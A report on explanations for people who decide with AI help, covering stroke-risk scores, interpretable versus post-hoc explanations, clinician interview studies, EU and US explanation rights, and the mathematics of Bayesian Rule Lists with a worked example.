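# Explanations for People Who Decide with AI: Bayesian Rule Lists and the Evidence on Human Decisions

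## Background: people who decide with a model's help

People in medicine, lending, criminal justice and defence make many decisions with the help of a model's predictions. An everyday example is the treatment of atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that keep blood from clotting, cut the risk of ischaemic stroke (the kind caused by a blockage) by 65% but roughly double the rate of major bleeding (Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues, 2025, *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention*).

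Suppose a man of 60 with high blood pressure has just learned that he has atrial fibrillation. His doctor works out his CHA2DS2-VASc score, which adds up points for risk factors such as heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, age and earlier stroke. He gets one point. In a table in the 2025 review *Anticoagulation for Stroke Prevention in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, one point corresponds to a stroke risk of 0.9%, which for this score means the risk over a year. If the 65% reduction holds for him, the drug would lower his risk to about 0.3%. Treating a thousand such men for a year would prevent roughly six strokes but cause some extra serious bleeds. Guidelines recommend neither for nor against the drug for patients at this level, as Dorsch and colleagues point out. The doctor also has to consider the man's risk of bleeding and his preferences, which the stroke score doesn't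 measure. *Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) names both as part of the treatment decision.

In this report, a human-in-the-loop decision is one in which a model gives a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final choice. Computer scientists, however, mostly use "human in the loop" for people who help to train a model, as Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) observe in *Crediting Humans*, while lawyers and regulators mean people who take part once the system is in use. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as someone involved in one particular algorithmic decision, as distinct from a human "on the loop", who oversees the process.

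The model estimates the chance of a stroke, but the doctor decides whether to prescribe and is responsible for the result. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) argues that because physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, they must understand why a program's recommendation is appropriate, and sometimes need to be persuaded that it is.

People can also be responsible in name only. A loan officer may approve whatever the credit score suggests, and Züger and colleagues report the criticism that firms can avoid the rules on fully automated decisions by adding a person who merely approves the output. The European Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, when it held that a decision still counts as automated if the human decision draws strongly on the system's output. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*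 (2025) warns that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control and that the person can end up as the scapegoat. Someone held responsible for a decision needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the prediction, and explanations are supposed to provide them.

### Readable models and explained black boxes

The doctor can redo the CHA2DS2-VASc sum by hand. That makes the score an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read it and work out its prediction directly. Researchers have built rivals that nobody could work through in this way. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia* describes a neural network that Jung and colleagues built from Korean insurance records, using 48 features and data from 150,989 patients. Its AUC was 0.727, against 0.651 for CHA2DS2-VASc. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a stroke above a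 random patient who doesn't; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Such a network is a black-box model because a person cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) explains that a model can be a black box because it is too complex or because it is secret. Its example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner does not publish the formula.

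There are two ways to give the decision-maker something to understand. A developer can train an interpretable model from the start, by restricting its form to, say, a few rules or a short table of points. Or the developer can train a black box and then apply a separate method that produces an account of its predictions, called a post-hoc explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, identifies the types most common in decision support:

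- **Feature attribution** assigns each input a share in the prediction. For the man of 60, it might show that high blood pressure pushed his estimated risk up and his age pulled it down. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for predicting stroke*, used SHAP, a popular method of this type, on patients with low stroke scores. Their title calls the models "interpretable", a looser use of the word than Rudin's.
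- **A counterfactual explanation** gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output: with normal blood pressure, the model would have put this man in the lowest risk group. This is a fact about the model. It doesn't follow that lowering his blood pressure would lower his actual risk by the same amount.
- **Example-based explanation** shows similar cases from the data, such as earlier patients whose outcomes matched what the model predicts for this one. The doctor then has to judge whether the resemblance is one that matters.

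Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. A doctor with an accurate local explanation of one patient's predicted risk might still have no idea how the model will score the next patient. A global ranking of features may not explain a single patient's prediction, because the features that matter most across thousands of patients may have had little effect on it.

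Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should not use post-hoc explanations. An explanation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes, cannot be perfect, because a perfect explanation would be the model itself and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but misdescribe how it makes them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, and both correlate with race. An explainer could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they accused COMPAS of depending on race.

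The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the black box with a simpler model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which are incomplete but not necessarily false. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered case through it and seeing whether the output changes.

People usually justify using a black box by its accuracy, but the evidence from stroke prediction is mixed. Xie and colleagues built a new points score from ten risk factors and found that it ranked patients neither significantly better nor significantly worse than two machine-learning methods, random forest and XGBoost. However, they gave all the models the same ten factors, so the more complex methods could not draw on the wider records that Jung's network used.

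### Reading a rule list

A rule list is one kind of interpretable model. It is an ordered series of if-then-else rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, introduced a method called Bayesian Rule Lists (BRL), which learns such lists from data. They wanted a better stroke score for patients like the man above, but they opened with a smaller example, a list that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Reworded slightly, it runs:

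```
IF       adult and male    THEN  chance of survival 21%  (19–23%)
ELSE IF  in 3rd class      THEN  chance of survival 44%  (38–51%)
ELSE IF  in 1st class      THEN  chance of survival 96%  (92–99%)
ELSE                             chance of survival 88%  (82–94%)
```

The "if" part of each rule is its antecedent. To get a prediction for a girl in third class, the reader starts at the top of the list. She is not an adult male, so the first rule doesn't apply. She is in third class, so the second one does, and the reader stops there with a 44% chance of survival. The range in brackets is a 95% credible interval, which means that, given the model and the data, the survival probability for this group has a 95% chance of lying between 38% and 51%. Letham and colleagues read this line as a prediction that the passenger was more likely to die than to survive, with third class as the reason.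 The interval extends just past 50%, so the data support that prediction, but not quite conclusively.

The order of the lines matters because each line applies only to people who match no earlier line. A man in first class gets 21% because the first rule applies to him. The 96% describes only the women and children of first class, and the 44% only the women and children of third. Someone who reads only the line about first class will badly misjudge the man's chances.

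For a reader who follows the order, the list is both a global and a local explanation. Its four lines are the whole model, and the line that applies is the reason for the individual prediction. No second model is used to explain the first, so fidelity is not an issue.

### From expert systems to decision lists

Letham and colleagues note that their lists have the same form as the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that held specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built to advise physicians on infections. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall that its explanations began with a command Shortliffe added to help programmers find errors, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the question the program was asking.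 Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of reasoning, and added HOW to move back down it.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. When the user types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. After a second WHY, it explains that immunosuppression helps to determine whether the patient has been taking corticosteroids. A third WHY leads to the diagnosis, because steroid treatment in a patient with bacterial meningitis is evidence for *E. coli* and two other organisms.

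These traces were faithful, since they displayed the rules the program actually used. But when Clancey built a teaching program for medical students on top of MYCIN, he was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student. One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The order of questions was also opaque. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because somebody had entered the corresponding rule earlier.

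Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, cite several accounts in which early expert systems were not adopted because their expert users did not understand the reasoning. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, which describes a US defence research effort, agree that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. They also blame the brittleness of these systems in messy real conditions, so poor explanations were probably not the only reason they failed. Still, MYCIN gives reason to doubt that faithfulness alone will satisfy users. Like the tetracycline rule, the Titanic list leaves out the underlying reasons. It gives the survival rate of women and children in third class but does not explain why so many of them died.

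The mathematical definition of a rule list came from a different line of work. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) defined a decision list as a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ). Each f is a test made of yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", each v is an answer of 0 or 1, and the last test is always true. The output for a case x is the v paired with the first test x passes. Rivest suggested thinking of the early items as exceptions and the later ones as the general pattern. MYCIN tried all the rules that bore on a question, whereas a decision list stops at the first match.

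Rivest studied what a computer can learn efficiently from examples. He proved that if each test has at most k conditions, for a fixed k, an algorithm can find a list that fits the examples, if one exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. So the rules no longer had to come from interviews with specialists. Such lists can also express everything that a decision tree of depth k can, and more. But Rivest defined them without reference to human readers, and a list that a machine can learn easily may be far too long for a person to use. BRL replaced the 0-or-1 answers with probabilities and built in a preference for short lists.

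### Three claims to test

Arguments for rule lists, and for explanations generally, tend to run together three claims that can come apart.

One claim is that people can read the model well enough to work out what it will predict, such as what the Titanic list will predict for a given passenger. Researchers call this ability simulatability. This claim is the easiest to test because each question has a right answer.

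Another is that people know when to trust the model: they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Being able to read the model doesn't guarantee this. A doctor who doesn't know about the teeth can follow the tetracycline rule perfectly but has no basis for deciding when a dangerous infection justifies breaking it. Reading the model might help a good deal in other cases. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it. The argument doesn't show whether judges would do so, or by the right amount.

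The last claim is that people decide better, and testing it depends on the comparison used. If doctors who see a prediction with an explanation outperform doctors who see neither, the prediction alone may account for the difference. Haag therefore separates this comparison from one with AI-only support, in which people see the prediction without an explanation. Gunning and Aha likewise plan for trials with and without explanations, and measure users' understanding, trust and task performance separately. For a rule list, the equivalent test is to show one group of doctors the whole list and another group only the percentage it produces, then compare their treatment decisions.

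## What people ask of an explanation: interviews, surveys and law

People who use a model's predictions, or live with the results, say they want explanations so that they can catch errors, learn something about the case, justify a decision to others or contest one, and know when to rely on the model. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built its explainable AI programme around such needs. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the target user as someone who depends on a system's output and so needs to understand the reasons for it. One example is an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to investigate activity that an algorithm has flagged. Gunning and Aha add that such algorithms often raise false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out.

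The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, its manager, Gunning (2017), listed six questions that a user might ask a system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a single output. Three more are about reliability: when the system succeeds, when it fails and when the user can trust it. The last is "How do I correct an error?"

A reader can answer the two questions about a single output directly from the Titanic list, by comparing the line that applies with the others. The credible intervals are less useful for judging reliability, because a group with a narrow interval may still contain people with very different chances of survival. If a passenger's record gives the wrong class, the reader can correct it and find the new prediction at once, but fixing a bad rule requires going back to the data.

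DARPA proposed three strategies for building systems that could answer such questions:

- **Deep explanation** means altering neural networks so that they learn features people can recognise, or training a second network to generate explanations.
- **Interpretable models** include Bayesian Rule Lists, which the call names as an example of a method that learns simpler, more compact models.
- **Model induction** is a form of post-hoc explanation. It infers an approximate, readable model from a black box's outputs for many inputs.

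The agency expected interpretable models to predict less well, because it saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate this tension with a graph they label "notional", meaning it doesn't plot any measurements.

### What users and designers report

DARPA's questions were a plausible guess at what users want to know. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compared a similar list with the experience of people who design AI products. They made the list by working out which questions people could answer with each existing explanation method, and grouped the questions into nine categories. Six concern the model's reasoning: how it works overall, why it made this prediction, why it didn't make another, what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different prediction, and how much could change without altering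 the prediction. The other three cover the training data, the output and the model's performance.

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users ask, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the remaining 46 as specific to one product and sorted the other 24 into five new forms.

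The designers also described what users do with the answers. One, who worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries, said that the user's next step depends on the reason for the delay. The user can do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. An explanation of the prediction helps here only if the features behind it are also causing the delay. Users of a tool that extracted information from clinical notes wanted to know how it did so, so that they could write their notes differently. Users of a medical imaging system needed to know which kinds of case it fails on.

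These are second-hand reports from one company, and the designers had products to promote. Liao and colleagues observe that product teams often worry about users trusting a system too little and hope that explanations will increase adoption, whereas a user may want to know when to distrust the system. One designer also said that doctors cared most about keeping their workflow intact, and that every added explanation made the tool fit into it less smoothly.

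In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six clinicians from intensive care and four from the emergency department of a children's hospital in Toronto. Half were still in specialist training. Each considered an imaginary case from their own field. In the intensive-care case, a model predicts that a patient is about to have a cardiac arrest, which the clinician had not suspected.

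The clinicians saw an explanation as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had driven a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also asked for a measure of the model's certainty, and suggested that it report only results with very high certainty because they already had too many alarms. They would accept a less accurate model as long as they could tell why its accuracy was lower.

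Some popular kinds of explanation did not appeal to the clinicians. They thought that seeing similar earlier patients might help with a difficult diagnosis, but that there was no time in intensive care for this or for counterfactuals. Tonekaboni and colleagues also point out that a feature can contribute heavily to a prediction without helping the doctor. If the follow-up is the same at every age, for example, highlighting age doesn't help the doctor choose it. A senior intensive-care clinician wanted to see the model's equation and its weights, but thought that this could become too much detail to be helpful.

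The sample was small, most of the clinicians already knew something about machine learning, and they were predicting how they would react to tools they had not used. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about such predictions. For 18 months, the researchers followed a team in Trondheim that was developing a model to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians which explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when looking at mock-ups.

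The team gave three clinicians only the model's prediction and waited for their questions. For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. The prediction for the second was also 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs, and one asked whether she could see what in the video had led to the prediction. The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch. When the prediction for the third infant was 8%, two clinicians went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and found a clenched fist. They knew that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. The graph showed them where to look, so they could judge the infant's movements themselves, even though it didn't explain how the model worked.

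For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and carried out a further assessment, on which the child did not do very well, but they still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy. They decided to monitor the child more closely, which could be useful or a waste of effort, depending on whether the child turns out to have the condition. The study also could not have shown an effect on the original treatment decisions, because the hospital allowed the team to reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had made those decisions.

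In all the interview evidence, people say what they would like to know and what makes them feel confident, but this doesn't show that they decide better once they have it. One of the junior clinicians in Toronto said they would give a number less weight without understanding exactly what it meant. If so, an explanation would lead them to give the model's advice more weight, which helps when the advice is right and is dangerous when it is wrong. Interviews can't show how often each happens.

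In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), learning what explanation methods can and cannot do changed little about what people asked for and didn't relieve their concerns. A European university hospital had assembled a panel of health professionals, other staff, medical students, patients and relatives. All 29 who answered the opening survey had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency. The panel's requests had more to do with the clinical stakes and human oversight. The panel was self-selected and came from one hospital, so the results don't show how common these views are. The end users in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) also wanted more than technical transparency. They wanted explanations that would help with practical reasoning and documentation.

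### One model, different questions

Much of the disagreement over what makes a good explanation disappears once we know who is asking. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, distinguishes developers who inspect the data or the model's structure, experts who check a prediction against knowledge of their field, and affected people who want to know why something happened or what could change it.

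Suppose a bank uses a rule list to assess loans, and one of its rules predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. An applicant the bank rejects under this rule has little use for the other rules, but she needs to know that the missed payment counted against her. She can then check whether the bank's record is right and work out whether it would help to apply again later.

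An auditor needs all the rules, as well as much information that isn't in the list. In the interviews by Liao and colleagues, questions about training data came up for both decision-makers and people in quality control. These questions covered how large the sample was, whether it was biased, which groups it included and what was missing from it. A readable rule list can leave all these questions unanswered. For instance, an auditor can't tell from the rules alone whether the bank's data contain only people to whom it has already lent.

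Developers want to find out what a model has learned and whether any of it is wrong. The Trondheim developers felt responsible for whether the predictions were correct, and wanted to know which patterns in the videos the model relied on. They assumed the clinicians would want the same. One developer later admitted that they had attributed their own aims to the users without asking. The clinicians were assessing a child and wanted to know whether their own assessment was sound.

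Doctors and loan applicants also differ in how much time they have. Intensive-care clinicians had no use for counterfactuals in an emergency, but a loan applicant has weeks to consider what she might change, so counterfactuals may be what she needs.

### Everyday explanation and a list of rules

An older body of research examines what people expect when they ask why. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew several lessons from them. He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

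Everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened rather than some alternative, which Miller calls the foil. If Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot, the heat explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either. People often leave the foil unstated, so the person explaining has to guess it. Miller also cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that some explanations aren't contrastive, since people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind.

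Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes out of many and don't expect a complete account. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical pattern leaves them dissatisfied unless they also learn what causes it. Explanation is also social, since the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes and the listener can ask further questions.

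A rule list answers contrastive questions rather well. If someone asks why the girl in third class got 44% rather than 96%, the answer is that she wasn't in first class. The last line of the list is harder to explain because it has no condition of its own. A woman in second class gets 88% there only because she is not an adult man, not in third class and not in first. This is a poor answer to a bare "why?", and it gets worse as the list grows, since every earlier rule adds another condition that she doesn't meet. But if the question is why she got 88% rather than 44%, it is enough to say that she wasn't in third class.

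A short list is selective too, but not in Miller's sense. The learning method selects conditions that predict survival and gives every reader the same ones, whereas a person would leave out what each listener already knows. The list is weakest on causes, since percentages for groups are the kind of statistical generalisation that, according to Miller's sources, is unsatisfying on its own. It also cannot answer follow-up questions. MYCIN, which let users ask WHY repeatedly, came closer to a conversation, but Miller argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not yet an explanation, because the user still has to work out which part matters.

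Designers can use this account to judge what will feel natural, but it rests mostly on how people explain ordinary events to each other and doesn't establish whether such explanations improve decisions made with a model. Miller notes that the person explaining and the person listening may have different goals. If the aim is to win trust, he says, a less likely explanation could be preferable to a more likely one because it is more convincing. That would undermine a human-in-the-loop decision, since the person is there partly to notice when the advice is bad.

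### The right to an explanation in European law

Lawmakers have paid most attention to the person affected by a decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

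A dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract clarified what counts as meaningful. The operator refused the contract to an Austrian customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that further details were a trade secret. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

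That court appointed an expert, whose proposed disclosures were close to what an auditor would want. The expert thought the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, so that she could verify all this.

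The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different line in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that the GDPR gives the customer a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The main purpose is to let her contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and she must be able to understand it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would therefore not be enough, but the agency can't refuse to explain its method because it is complicated. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, in which the agency tells her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. According to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an agency that claims trade secrets must hand the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing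 interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The Court didn't compare interpretable models with black boxes, and its ruling doesn't require either. A list of four rules would probably meet its standard without further work, since the list is the method applied and is short enough to understand. A list of 60 rules might fail for the same reason as a formula. Counterfactuals can also explain black boxes, although a single counterfactual may leave out much of the "procedure and principles" that the Court also asked for.

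These rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so they do not cover a doctor who looks at a risk score and then decides for herself. The Schufa ruling extends them to cases where the person draws strongly on the score, but not to genuine human judgement. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

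### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person takes a real part. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it or decide not to use it. These requirements are close to DARPA's list of questions but add a warning about overreliance. The article doesn't prescribe any particular kind of explanation.

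Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published on 24 July 2026, changed the timetable. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use. These uses include employment, law enforcement and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, follows a separate timetable.

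Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, from the organisation that used the AI system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions with a human in the loop. Explaining the model alone would therefore not be enough. A loan officer who overrode the score, or followed it for her own reasons, would have to say so.

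It is less clear when this right begins. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the exceptions that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended text do not include Article 86, so formally the right is already in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. A loan applicant who invoked the right before then could face a dispute over whether it applies.

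### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has required lenders to explain credit refusals for much longer, but the duty is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say how to request them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender can't just reply that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored.

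According to the official commentary on the rule, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows the lender to name a factor without saying how it counted, so an applicant whose notice cites "length of residence" may have to guess that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. The counterfactual that the European court suggested would show her how much longer she needed to stay. With a rule list, the lender can usually take the reasons from the line that applied. It is harder to give reasons to applicants who reach the final "else", because that line has no conditions to cite.

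## How Bayesian Rule Lists learn a readable model

A lender can take its reasons from a rule list only if the list is short enough to read and accurate enough to use. BRL searches for such a list using records of past cases with known outcomes. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2013), in *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, called an earlier version of the method the Bayesian List Machine.

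Learning a good list is hard because the rules depend on one another. The usual algorithms for decision trees, which are close relatives of rule lists, choose the split that looks best at the top of the tree, then the best one below it, and so on. As Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*, point out, a mistake near the top is difficult to undo, and the tree then grows long and hard to read. BRL compares whole lists instead. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible list before anyone looks at the outcomes, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which measures how well the list accounts for those outcomes. The result is proportional to the posterior:

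```
p(list | data)  ∝  p(outcomes | list) × p(list)
  posterior           likelihood         prior
```

### Collecting candidate antecedents

There are too many possible combinations of conditions to consider them all, so BRL first builds a pool of candidate antecedents by frequent-itemset mining, which finds features that often occur together. The user sets the minimum share of cases an antecedent must apply to (its minimum support) and the maximum number of conditions it may contain.

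Letham and colleagues used the insurance records of 12,586 people on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, who had all been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The possible predictors were age, sex and every drug and medical condition recorded before the diagnosis, more than 4,100 features in all. These features can form over eight million pairs. The researchers kept only antecedents that used at most two features and applied to at least 10% of patients, which left about 2,200.

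*Decision Rules*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains how one mining algorithm, Apriori, avoids checking every pair. Apriori discards each condition that is too rare and combines only the rest, since a pair can't be more common than either of its parts. If 6% of patients have gout, no pair that includes gout can reach 10%. Letham and colleagues used another algorithm, FP-Growth, but the choice affects only speed, because any such algorithm finds every antecedent within the limits.

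Mining doesn't use data on who had a stroke, so a condition found in 2% of patients could never enter the stroke list, however strongly it predicted stroke. Numbers also have to be divided into ranges before mining. Letham and colleagues divided age at 50, 60, 70 and 80, so a list can't use age to distinguish a 61-year-old from a 69-year-old, but a patient's predicted risk may jump when they turn 70.

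### A preference for short lists

The prior describes a way of drawing a list at random from the pool. Write the list as d = (r₁, …, rₘ), where m is the number of rules before the final "else" and rⱼ is the antecedent of rule j. Let cⱼ be the number of conditions in rⱼ, and K the number of antecedents in the pool. BRL draws the length m, then for each rule in turn draws a size cⱼ and an antecedent of that size. The probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of these draws:

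```
p(d) = p(m) × p(c₁) p(r₁) × p(c₂) p(r₂) × … × p(cₘ) p(rₘ)

p(m)  = (λ^m / m!)   ÷ (sum of λ^k / k! for k = 0, 1, …, K)
p(cⱼ) = (η^cⱼ / cⱼ!) ÷ (sum of η^k / k! for each size k still available)
p(rⱼ) = 1 ÷ (number of unused antecedents with cⱼ conditions)
```

The formulas for m and cⱼ are Poisson distributions, which statisticians often use for counts, truncated to exclude impossible values. A list can't have more rules than the pool has antecedents, and a rule can't have a size for which no antecedents remain. For example, if the pool holds only two antecedents with four conditions and the list has already used both, the next rule must have a different size.

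The user sets λ (lambda) to the desired list length and η (eta) to the desired number of conditions per rule. When the pool is large compared with λ, the average length of a list drawn from the prior is close to λ. The limit on rule size can shift the average number of conditions per rule, which is close to η only if η is small compared with the largest size allowed. In the stroke study, λ was 3, η was 1 and rules could have one or two conditions. Under the prior, a rule then has one condition with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, for an average of 1.33.

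The prior favours short lists mainly because each extra rule multiplies a list's probability by another factor p(rⱼ), which is tiny when the pool is large. Any particular long list therefore usually has a much lower prior probability than any particular short one. The Poisson distribution for m matters less. With λ = 3, it gives a length of three rules a higher probability than a length of zero, but that probability is divided among the many possible lists of three rules.

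### Scoring a list against the outcomes

To calculate the likelihood, BRL assigns each patient to the first line that applies. Let aⱼ be the number of patients at line j who had a stroke and bⱼ the number who did not, with j = 0 for the "else" line. BRL assumes that everyone at a line has the same unknown risk of stroke, θⱼ (theta).

Before seeing the outcomes, BRL gives θⱼ a Dirichlet distribution, which for two labels is the same as a beta distribution. Its parameters α₁ and α₀ act like imaginary earlier patients, α₁ with a stroke and α₀ without. Letham and colleagues set both to 1, which makes every risk between 0% and 100% equally likely at the outset. BRL then averages the probability of the observed outcomes over all possible values of θⱼ. Multiplying the results for all the lines gives the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

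```
p(outcomes | d) ∝ product over j = 0, 1, …, m of

      Γ(aⱼ + α₁) × Γ(bⱼ + α₀)
      ------------------------
       Γ(aⱼ + bⱼ + α₁ + α₀)
```

Γ is the gamma function, which for a whole number k equals (k − 1)!. With α₁ = α₀ = 1, a line with a strokes and b non-strokes therefore contributes

```
a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!
```

For outcomes with more than two labels, such as mild, moderate and severe, the same formula has a count and an α for each label.

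The score is higher for lines whose patients mostly had the same outcome, as Yang and colleagues note. A line with seven strokes and one non-stroke scores 1/72, while a line with four of each scores 1/630. A rule therefore raises the likelihood if it separates patients who had strokes from those who didn't.

Even before the prior is taken into account, a rule that splits patients into groups with the same stroke rate lowers the likelihood. Suppose 20 patients, ten of whom had strokes, are split into two groups of ten with five strokes each. The likelihood falls by roughly half, from 1/3,879,876 to 1/7,683,984, because the list now has two unknown risks when one would be enough.

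### A worked example with 20 patients

Suppose that ten of 20 patients had a stroke. Antecedent A, say "has had a stroke before", covers eight of the 20, seven of whom had another stroke. Of the other 12 patients, three had a stroke. Should the list include this rule or give everyone the same risk?

The eight patients contribute 7! × 1! / 9! = 1/72, and the other 12 contribute 3! × 9! / 13! = 1/2,860. The likelihood of the one-rule list is their product, 1/205,920. The empty list, which has only an "else", puts all 20 patients in one group, so its likelihood is 10! × 10! / 21! = 1/3,879,876. The outcomes are therefore about 18.8 times as likely under the one-rule list as under the empty list.

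Suppose the pool contains 50 antecedents, each with one condition, and λ = 3. Going from no rules to one multiplies the Poisson term by 3. Choosing this antecedent from the 50 multiplies the prior by 1/50. The choice of size has no effect because all the antecedents are the same size. The prior ratio is 3/50, so the posterior ratio is 18.8 × 3/50, or about 1.13. Despite the large difference between the two groups, the list with the rule is only slightly more probable than the list without it.

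This caution makes sense because, among 50 antecedents, a few may separate 20 patients well by luck. With 500 antecedents, the posterior ratio would fall to about 0.11, making the empty list almost nine times as probable as this one. But with 40 patients and outcomes in the same proportions, the ratio for the original pool of 50 antecedents would rise from 1.13 to about 49.

The stroke study also had enough data to outweigh the prior. Letham and colleagues set λ to 3, but their lists had six rules before the "else".

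For a given list, the predicted risk at a line is (a + 1) / (a + b + 2), the share of strokes after adding one imaginary patient of each kind. The one-rule list therefore predicts 8/10 for patients with an earlier stroke and 4/14 for the others:

```
IF    previous stroke  THEN  stroke risk 80%  (52–97%)
ELSE                         stroke risk 29%  (9–54%)
```

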